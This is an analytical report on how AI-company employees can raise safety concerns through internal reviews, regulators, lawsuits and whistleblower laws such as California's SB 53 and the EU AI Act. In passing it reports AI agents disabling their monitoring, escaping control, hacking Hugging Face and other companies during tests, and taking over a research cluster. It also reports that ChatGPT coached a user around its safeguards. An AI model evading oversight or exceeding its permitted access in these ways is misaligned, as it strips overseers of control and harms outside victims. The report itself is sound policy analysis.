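In April 2026 Farrow said that he and Marantz had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings on OpenAI in oral briefings, and that the only written account was a press release of about 800 words. Legal experts told him this was extraordinary. He contrasted it with the same firm's investigations of the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. For the previous two years, people who wanted to know more had assumed that a written report existed. OODA Loop (2024) had reported that the lawyers submitted one and that OpenAI published only a summary.

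The contrast is not quite fair, because Enron and WorldCom were already bankrupt and under investigation by prosecutors when those reports appeared, so they had much less to protect. OpenAI was a growing company with investors, rivals and a chief executive it wanted to keep. Its lawyers could reasonably have advised it to write down as little as possible.

Briefing the board orally, without a written report, was still bad for accountability, because directors who join later have to trust someone else's memory of the briefing. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who had since joined the board had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. With a written report, the company could have settled the argument by checking who had a copy. Farrow also pointed out that shareholders in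 a Delaware company can demand certain corporate records. Because no report was written, they cannot obtain one.

The public learned more about the dismissal from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In July 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give him documents about Altman's dismissal (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). At the trial in 2026, several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, and both sides' emails, texts and diary entries became evidence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

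OpenAI won when the judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not settle the old board's complaint about Altman, but the trial put former directors under oath in public, which OpenAI's own review had not done. Musk could force this because he had a legal claim and could pay for years of litigation, while an ordinary employee with the same suspicions would have neither the claim nor the money.

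OpenAI's board announced several reforms along with the review, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and the anonymous hotline that employees use today. The hotline came too late for employees to use it to give WilmerHale information in confidence.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google is a useful comparison because, as far as anyone has reported, it did not use an outside reviewer. In late 2020 the company asked Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the ethics of large language models, Fortune (2020) reported. She objected by email and set conditions for staying. Google treated the email as a resignation, while she says the company fired her.

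The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition demanding transparency about her departure. The final count was close to 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other outside supporters. ZDNet's *Google fires top ethical AI expert Margaret Mitchell* recounts that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the company had handled the matter and promised to restore employees' trust. Google then investigated its own conduct.

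Google announced the end of that inquiry on 19 February 2021 but declined to say what it had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, sent staff a list of changes. Google would tie pay for vice-presidents and above partly to diversity goals, and streamline the process for publishing research. Human resources would review "sensitive" departures, and the company would more than double the staff working on employee retention, KTVZ reported.

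These changes amount to a partial admission that Google handled Gebru's departure badly, because a company rarely writes a new procedure for sensitive departures after one it thinks went well. Dean also apologised and said that Google should have handled the situation with more sensitivity. But the petitioners had asked for transparency, and in his apology Dean did not say who had decided to reject the paper, or whether Google had pushed Gebru out because her research was inconvenient. Gebru responded that the company was promising some of what she had asked for "without holding anyone accountable".

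On the same day, Google fired Mitchell. According to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said that a review of her conduct had confirmed multiple violations of its rules, including taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Privacy law and fear of lawsuits can justify silence about personnel matters, but Google was evidently willing to announce these findings on the day it refused to release the results of its investigation into itself.

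A source told Axios that Mitchell had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. She may well have broken security rules by doing so. Employees who do not trust an official inquiry have a motive to collect evidence themselves, but doing so can give the company a reason to dismiss them.

### What separates the cases

| | Microsoft, first review | Microsoft, second review | OpenAI | Google |
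|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Microsoft and an outside firm it did not name | Covington & Burling, with technical consultants | WilmerHale | Google |
| Who chose them | Microsoft | Microsoft | Two new directors | Google |
| Main question | Had anyone used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza? | Was The Guardian right about Unit 8200? | Why did the board dismiss Altman, and did his conduct require it? | How had Google handled Gebru's departure? |
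| Who set the question | Microsoft | Microsoft, in response to The Guardian | The two directors, though WilmerHale could add issues | Google |
| Who received the findings | Microsoft | Microsoft | The two directors; who else is in dispute | Google's management |
| What the company published | A short statement | An announcement and a later summary | A summary | The policy changes, but no findings |
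| What changed | Nothing that Microsoft announced | Microsoft disabled some services and opened a new reporting channel | Altman rejoined the board; OpenAI created a hotline | Rules on departures, publishing and executive pay |

In every case the company or its directors chose the investigators and received the findings, so that arrangement cannot explain why only one review led to action on the main complaint. The second Microsoft review differed in that The Guardian had already published a detailed allegation, so the company could not quietly narrow the question. If Covington had found nothing, the newspaper could have challenged the result with its own documents. At OpenAI, hardly anyone outside the company could compare the summary with the evidence until the New Yorker reporters and Musk's lawyers obtained some of it.

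However, outside evidence alone did not get Google to release any findings. Gebru had her paper and her own record of events, and she described the dispute in public.

Microsoft's reviewers also had a written rule to apply. The terms of service prohibited customers from using Azure for mass surveillance of civilians, so the reviewers could compare what the ministry was doing with what it had agreed to. There was no written rule about how candid OpenAI's chief executive had to be with his board, so WilmerHale could decide only that the directors had been free to dismiss him but not required to. Staff who worry about dangerous AI systems therefore have a reason to press for specific safety commitments before anything goes wrong. A reviewer can establish whether a company ran a promised test much more easily than whether its managers were too relaxed about risk.

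The effect of publication is less clear. Microsoft promised in August to release its findings, which made it embarrassing to end the review without saying anything and may have encouraged the company to act. But companies are probably more willing to publish findings that do them little harm. Microsoft could announce that a customer's use of its services raised concerns, disable those services and keep most of its relationship with the customer. OpenAI would have had to publish details about the man it had just reinstated, and Google would have had to discuss its own executives.

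The one complaint that led to direct action was against a customer, while the others were against people who ran the company, and that difference could explain much of the pattern. Outside evidence, a written rule and a promise to publish were also all present in the same review. Three companies are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, or whether any of them did. Comparing Microsoft's two reviews helps somewhat, because the company, the customer and the protesters' complaint were the same in both. But the protests had continued over the summer, and the second review had a named law firm and a more precise question as well as new evidence.

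These disputes are also unusually famous. Companies commission many reviews that never reach the newspapers. Some may have led managers to fix a problem quietly, while others may have changed nothing despite having all the advantages of the Covington review.

Farrow has suggested stricter requirements for companies to keep written, public records of internal investigations like WilmerHale's. This would stop a company from giving its directors only an oral account. But it could also make lawyers more cautious about what they put in a report, and executives slower to commission one. A milder version would require a written report for the full board and a public statement of the question the lawyers investigated, the evidence they examined and anything they could not see.

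Without such a law, staff who want a review have to negotiate its terms, and they have the most leverage before they agree to drop their protest or leave. OpenAI's departing directors had that chance in 2023 and secured an investigation, but nobody has reported that they also secured a promise of written findings.

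## What happens when workers take their case to public authorities?

A public authority can investigate a company without its permission, and can go to court if the company withholds documents. But the people who complain give up most of their influence, because officials decide whether to act, which law applies and how much to tell anyone, including the person who complained.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026, after issuing a subpoena in September. To win, he has to prove more than carelessness, so his lawyers argue that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and that its testing was a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that puts the community at large at risk. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make the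 company change its practices and give up any profits from those practices.

Authorities can also wait weeks for the evidence they demand. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when Bonta sued, seven weeks after the subpoena, his office said OpenAI still had not answered "detailed questions" about its cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. A company can lawfully object to a demand, negotiate over its wording or ask a judge to narrow it, and each step takes time.

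Seven weeks is still quick compared with the process in Canada, where privacy commissioners opened an investigation of ChatGPT in 2023 and published their findings in May 2026. They concluded that OpenAI had gathered personal information without valid consent, but by then the company had retired the early models concerned, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. The federal office called the matter conditionally resolved, while British Columbia and Alberta called it unresolved, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

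Some investigations never become public. The SEC, the US financial regulator, usually investigates in private. In December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman for a lack of candour, the SEC subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had misled investors. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled* summarises the Wall Street Journal article that first made this public.

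### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

In June 2024 one or more current or former OpenAI employees filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's employment and exit agreements. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the agency's chair asking for an immediate investigation.

The SEC prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) describes how OpenAI allegedly broke this rule. The company allegedly barred staff from disparaging it, with no exception for reports to the SEC, and required them to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Staff also allegedly had to keep these agreements secret and give up the rewards that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers.

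The complaint was a clever way to put a safety concern to an agency with no responsibility for AI safety. The SEC could hardly have judged whether OpenAI was testing its models properly, but it could review a contract. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) explains that the complaint also asked for an inquiry into any underlying misconduct that staff had been too intimidated to disclose. That request was much harder to meet, because investigators would have had to find out what staff had not told them and then connect it to securities law.

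The lawyers sent a copy of the letter to Congress, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reports that the newspaper obtained it from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The SEC had responded to the complaint, but the reporters could not establish whether it was investigating. Grassley seems to have been unsure too, since on 1 August he asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how often employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, which was a good test of whether the consent rule had mattered in practice.

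No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. The company began changing its terms in May, a month before the complaint, when it cancelled the ban on disparagement. A spokeswoman said in Portland Press Herald (2024) that it had since updated its documents and that its policy protected reports to any government agency. The complaint may have sped up or widened these changes.

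A company can be penalized for a contract even if it agrees to correct it. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering contractor KBR, which had agreed to fix its wording, and in January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements that restricted its clients. Recent penalties have been smaller. In May 2026 Foot Locker paid $148,000 because 148 former employees had signed away their right to whistleblower rewards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). OpenAI's staff had complained about the same kind of waiver. At the same rate of $1,000 a contract, a thousand contracts would cost OpenAI $1 million, which would hardly affect it. A published order would probably have mattered more than the fine, because lawyers at other AI companies would have read it.

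### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, a group of former OpenAI employees appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, about OpenAI's plan to move control of its business from its nonprofit to a for-profit company. Bonta supervises charitable assets in California, and Jennings represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity. Either official could have gone to court to stop the plan, which gave both the bargaining power to ask for information and concessions without first proving that the company had broken a law.

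Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter, urged the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain how the plan served its charitable purpose, and to keep the nonprofit in control. Fortune counted nine former employees among its more than 30 signatories, who also included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. An AP report in Newsday put the number of former employees behind the appeal at ten, including Page Hedley, who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. The letter relied largely on public documents, such as OpenAI's charter and Altman's testimony to Congress, and its case did not depend on revealing secrets.

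The former employees' letter did not cause the investigation. Jennings had begun her review six months earlier, on 9 October 2024, after news reports about the plan. The letter may have made the officials more confident, but its effect is difficult to judge because more than fifty Californian organisations also petitioned Bonta, according to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. On 5 May 2025, less than three weeks after the letter's date, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

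They also kept pressing their case after the announcement. In its *Update* (2025), Not for Private Gain called the new plan a possible step in the right direction and asked for details. Meanwhile, in a letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI (2025) maintained that many of the legal arguments in a petition against it collapsed "under a fair account of the facts".

In October 2025, the two officials agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions. The former employees and their co-signatories had listed six safeguards they feared OpenAI would drop, and OpenAI's memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) preserved some of them.

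| Safeguard the signatories wanted to keep | What the California terms provide |
|---|---|
| The charitable purpose comes before profit | Required for safety and security decisions only |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | The nonprofit's directors owe it, and they appoint and can remove the for-profit company's directors |
| A cap on investors' profits | No mention |
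| A majority of independent directors | Required on the for-profit company's board |
| Any artificial general intelligence belongs to the nonprofit | No mention, though the nonprofit can use the company's research and models |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is close to building it | OpenAI will publish the charter that contains this promise |

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Hedley called this power and the rule on safety decisions two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

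Jennings hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had conducted a "robust investigation" over a year and a half. The public saw the conditions but not the evidence behind them. In the memorandum, Bonta said he was relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told him. His promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts, so an insider who can show that it omitted some could be very useful to him, even long after the deal. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of Californian groups, asked him to reopen the agreement because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit.

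After a year, OpenAI had met at least one condition rather narrowly. It had to add a director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now sit only on its board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal. OpenAI also owes Bonta "timely information" about its operations and must make its senior managers available to meet his staff every quarter, but he still needed a subpoena after the Hugging Face hack.

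### The Kenyan moderators' petition

Workers far from a company's headquarters may have no official who can take up their case. In July 2023 four Kenyans who had helped to make ChatGPT safer petitioned their parliament to investigate how OpenAI and its contractor, Sama, had treated them. They had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train its software to recognise such material. They said the work had damaged their mental health and that they had received too little support. Sama replied that it had offered counselling. Time magazine had reported in January 2023 that workers on the contract took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

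The four asked for an inquiry and for laws to regulate this kind of outsourcing. Kenyan parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, but OpenAI's managers and files were in California, and its contract with Sama had ended early the year before. If parliament ever completed an inquiry into that contract, the findings did not become widely known. The government was also promoting Kenya as a place for foreign technology companies to send work, which gave politicians a reason not to press the matter.

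Unlike a petition to politicians, a lawsuit obliges a judge to make a decision. Kenyan moderators who had worked on Facebook sued its owner, Meta, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed their case to go ahead.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous year.

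An automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen OpenAI employees then debated whether to call the police. The Wall Street Journal reported this from anonymous sources, and Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises its article. Some employees wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. In a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said that it reported users only when it saw an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm, and that unexpected police visits can distress people and raise privacy concerns.

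The decision was harder than it looks now. Many people write about violence without intending any, and police could not follow up every case. Officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. We cannot know whether a call from OpenAI would have changed anything. But the employees who favoured calling wanted to alert the police while it might still help, and they lost the argument inside the company. One of them could have phoned the police, but only by going against the company's decision and passing on a user's private conversations.

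After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The public learned on 20 February, when the Journal published its story, that OpenAI's staff had argued eight months earlier about calling the RCMP. The RCMP were already examining the attacker's devices and would have known about the ChatGPT account without the newspaper, but they would have been much less likely to announce the staff's debate.

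This was a leak to the press, and nobody has reported that any employee took the matter to an official body. An employee who reports to an authority can often do so in confidence and with some legal protection, and can hand over documents that investigators can use, but may wait years without hearing anything. A leak can get officials' attention within a day, but they have only a newspaper article and must get the evidence from the company.

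Officials paid attention. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, about what the company would change. She disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released the attacker's name. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that she promised better detection of banned users who return and a direct contact for Canadian police. She also promised stronger procedures for conversations that "cross the line into an imminent and credible risk". OpenAI had applied almost the same standard in 2025, so it is unclear whether the company would report the same conversations today.

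Altman later apologised for the failure to alert the police, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*, and families of the victims went to court. Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that British Columbia's government was considering its own legal action in July. The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation, asked OpenAI for information, and then ordered it to produce documents. By 30 October OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

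The privacy commissioner's office can examine how a company handles personal information, and so whether OpenAI could lawfully have told the police. It is less obviously the right body to answer the employees' question of whether OpenAI should have done so, or to judge whether its leaders gave enough weight to the staff who disagreed.

Journalists continued to learn more than officials did. In September, seven months after the shooting, an American reporter for *Mother Jones* published some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. British Columbia's attorney general said the conversations shocked her (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). The reporter had learned that ChatGPT taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, and he was still trying to get answers from OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says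 Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026).

### The European Commission's inquiry

As far as anyone has reported, insiders played no part in the European Commission's plan to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. On 31 July 2026, the day after Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, Commission officials said that both developers had told them about the incidents before going public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official as saying that they might follow up more formally.

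In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the European Union. In December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month but might wait until January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies.

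Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for unsafe conduct, up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. METR and Redwood had no such powers when they asked OpenAI for data. The hacks took place before the Commission's powers began, but the developers' duties under the Act had started to apply a year earlier, so developers may still be held responsible.

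The companies' best defence is probably that they were doing research. The Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before a company puts it on the market, or models that exist only for scientific research. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. If the exemption covers everything that happens to such a model, the Commission has little to investigate.

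A developer of the most capable models must assess and reduce the serious risks they pose, and Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the hacks as a failure of that assessment, even though they happened during internal research. Another possible argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, since OpenAI's agents attacked a real company over the internet. However, the people who wrote the Act were presumably thinking of planned trials, not escapes. The minority of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol could also matter if OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe.

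The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside the laboratory. It would be strange for it to also protect a company whose experiment broke into someone else's servers, but a court may have to decide whether it does. The Commission also has political reasons to be cautious, since Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### What insiders add

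A regulator that can learn of an incident from the company and then demand its files may still want information from employees. Bonta has a subpoena and a lawsuit, but when he sued, his office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

Insiders are useful partly because investigators have to know what to ask for. A subpoena would have produced the two employees' emails about weak monitoring only if it was worded broadly enough or someone had told the regulator they existed. Insiders can also point out omissions in a company's answers, such as those emails, which OpenAI left out of its August reply to Greg Casar. This is particularly useful in Europe, where an incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

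Insiders can also help prove what a company knew. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. According to the Associated Press, he relies partly on the company's publications, including an October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring. But OpenAI published that report after the hack, so he needs messages from the spring or testimony from people who were in the meetings to show what its leaders understood before the hack.

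Officials may also misunderstand what happened. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said the company had "released" an experimental model that then broke into other networks, but OpenAI had only been testing the model internally. That distinction is central to the argument about Europe's research exemption, and anyone who had worked on the test could have explained it quickly.

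Regulators may come to depend more on employees if companies decide that disclosing incidents leads to lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents, and both may now face formal proceedings. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should disclose less next time. OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face hack quiet for long, because the victim had already gone to the police. But the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster had no outside victim to report it. If OpenAI had said nothing about that attack, a regulator would probably have learned of it only from an employee.

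## What does the law protect when an employee goes outside the company?

An employee who tells a regulator about an incident the company has kept quiet takes a legal risk as well as a professional one. American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so the employee needs a law that covers both what they reported and whom they told. Most whistleblower laws protect reports of suspected illegality to a public authority or a superior at work, so they may not cover a warning about a dangerous but lawful test, or a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR.

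### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, closes part of this gap by protecting some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025), six months before the Hugging Face hack. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Several duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

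Within these companies, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a death after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A researcher who studies whether agents evade monitoring almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the service that supplies agents with software packages may not, even though OpenAI's agents escaped through such a service. Contractors do not qualify, because the California Legislature removed them from the bill before passing it, and neither do METR's staff, because they don't work for the developer.

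A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage, not counting a fall in the value of shares. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

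OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and escaped control, but nobody died and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The lower damage would not have ruled out a report in the spring, because the employee would have been reporting a risk rather than a loss. They would have needed reasonable cause to believe that poorly monitored hacking agents could foreseeably do far more harm than these agents eventually did. This is a respectable argument, but the company's lawyers could have contested every step.

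An employee has an easier route if the company has broken SB 53 itself. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. An engineer who thinks monitoring is too weak can therefore check whether it falls short of what the company promised in its framework, but a vague framework gives staff fewer violations to report.

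SB 53 also protects disclosures only if they go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Evaluators and journalists are not on the list. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It evidently means California's, because the same section points employees to the state's hotline. The paper also asks whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, which the law's text does not settle.

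SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Developers must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. OpenAI's ordinary procedure for safety concerns doesn't guarantee the updates or the sharing, so a covered employee there would do well to write that they are reporting under SB 53.

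If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. They must show that their report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the decision to punish them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if the employee had not made the report. A judge can grant temporary relief before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other staff, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins may also recover lawyers' fees.

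Luskin thinks the definitions are so demanding that the law is nearly unusable. She overstates one point, that a whistleblower must show more than a good-faith belief in the danger. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe, which is an ordinary standard in whistleblower law. Her criticism of the remedies is stronger. SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages, and it allows employment contracts that send disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Its fines of up to $1 million apply to false statements, missing incident reports and breaches of the framework, but not to retaliation.

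An older California statute makes up for some of this. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, reprinted by Shouse Law, protects almost any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of a law or regulation. They can report it to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for staff who are not covered employees, so the engineer who maintains the package service can still report that the company has broken SB 53, but can't safely report a danger that breaks no law.

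The remedies under section 1102.5 are also clearer. Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* lists reinstatement, back pay, compensation for emotional distress and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. Since 2024, courts must presume retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut this. An employee has three years to sue, or one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office that employers can post at work, gives the number of the attorney general's hotline, whose staff refer callers to the appropriate authority.

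The section includes a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee. AIWI calls this insufficient because staff at leading AI companies often earn several hundred thousand dollars a year. The penalty alone is insufficient, but back pay rises with salary, so a company that illegally fires a senior researcher could owe far more.

SB 53 and Section 1102.5 leave the weakest remedies to employees who report a danger that is still legal, the people SB 53 was meant to help. Section 1102.5 does not cover their reports, and SB 53 is vague about monetary remedies. Luskin points out that California judges have long allowed people to sue over dismissals that violate public policy, which may fill the gap. No reported ruling on SB 53's whistleblower rules settles this.

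The laws also treat trade secrets differently. Section 1102.5 does not protect employees from action by their employer for violating trade-secret confidentiality. SB 53 has no such exception, although it directs the attorney general to consider trade secrets carefully before passing a report to anyone else. The difference could matter a great deal for warnings about monitoring, which are hard to separate from a model's design.

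### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original bill protected employees and contractors who reported AI safety risks, but legislators removed that part. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that New York's labour law already covered most or all of it. He had a point, because since 2022 that law has protected workers, including individual contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims. It is therefore broader in some respects than SB 53, which California wrote specifically for AI.

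US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. Josh Hawley, who later opened the Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, is a co-sponsor. According to Luskin, the bill would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, would not require them to prove that anyone had broken a law, and would cancel arbitration agreements. Legisletter's *S. 1792* adds that an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

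In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups supporting the bill, addressed to the chair of the committee that handles it. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed the bill in committee in July 2026, and nobody had reported a vote by early December. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though the sponsors could introduce it again. Legisletter describes the bill as protecting warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss, so even if it passed, it would still not cover a conversation with METR.

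### Older federal laws

Existing federal law offers some protection, but Congress and regulators designed it for other purposes. The SEC rule against impeding reports, which OpenAI staff invoked in their 2024 complaint, applies to both private and publicly traded companies. An employee may have a securities violation to report if they know that executives misled investors about a serious incident, but not if they are only worried about the next model.

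That rule removes an obstacle to reporting, but protection from dismissal comes from separate laws. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only whistleblowers who have gone to the SEC, so an employee fired after telling only a manager cannot rely on it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect employees who report fraud against shareholders internally or to Congress, but mainly at publicly traded companies. It covers staff at Google and Microsoft, and would cover those at any AI developer that lists its shares.

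The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees, contractors and consultants immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer can therefore show a lawyer the part of a model's design that makes a safety claim false, and ask what to do about it. The immunity does not stop the company from firing the engineer, or excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence. It also usually doesn't cover disclosure to an outside evaluator, who is not a government official and usually not a lawyer.

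The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 may also protect employees who act together. It covers "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection, even if the workers have no union. If several engineers wrote to a newspaper about their hours or their fear of unfair dismissal, their employer generally could not punish them for it.

Employees would be much less protected if they wrote about the product rather than their own working conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, refused to protect nursing-home employees who had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were complaining about the residents' conditions and not their own. An open letter warning that a model endangers the public is much like that phone call. Staff could strengthen their case by connecting the danger to their own work, for example by objecting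 that managers make them run unsafe tests or have punished colleagues who complained.

The act also excludes supervisors, who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct other people, and managers who shape company policy. Many senior AI researchers lead teams, so the people whose objections would worry a company most may have no protection under this law.

### Europe

Employees in the European Union have broader protection. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires member states to protect people who learn of breaches of EU law through their work and report them. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *AI Act*, the directive has covered breaches of that act since 2 August 2026.

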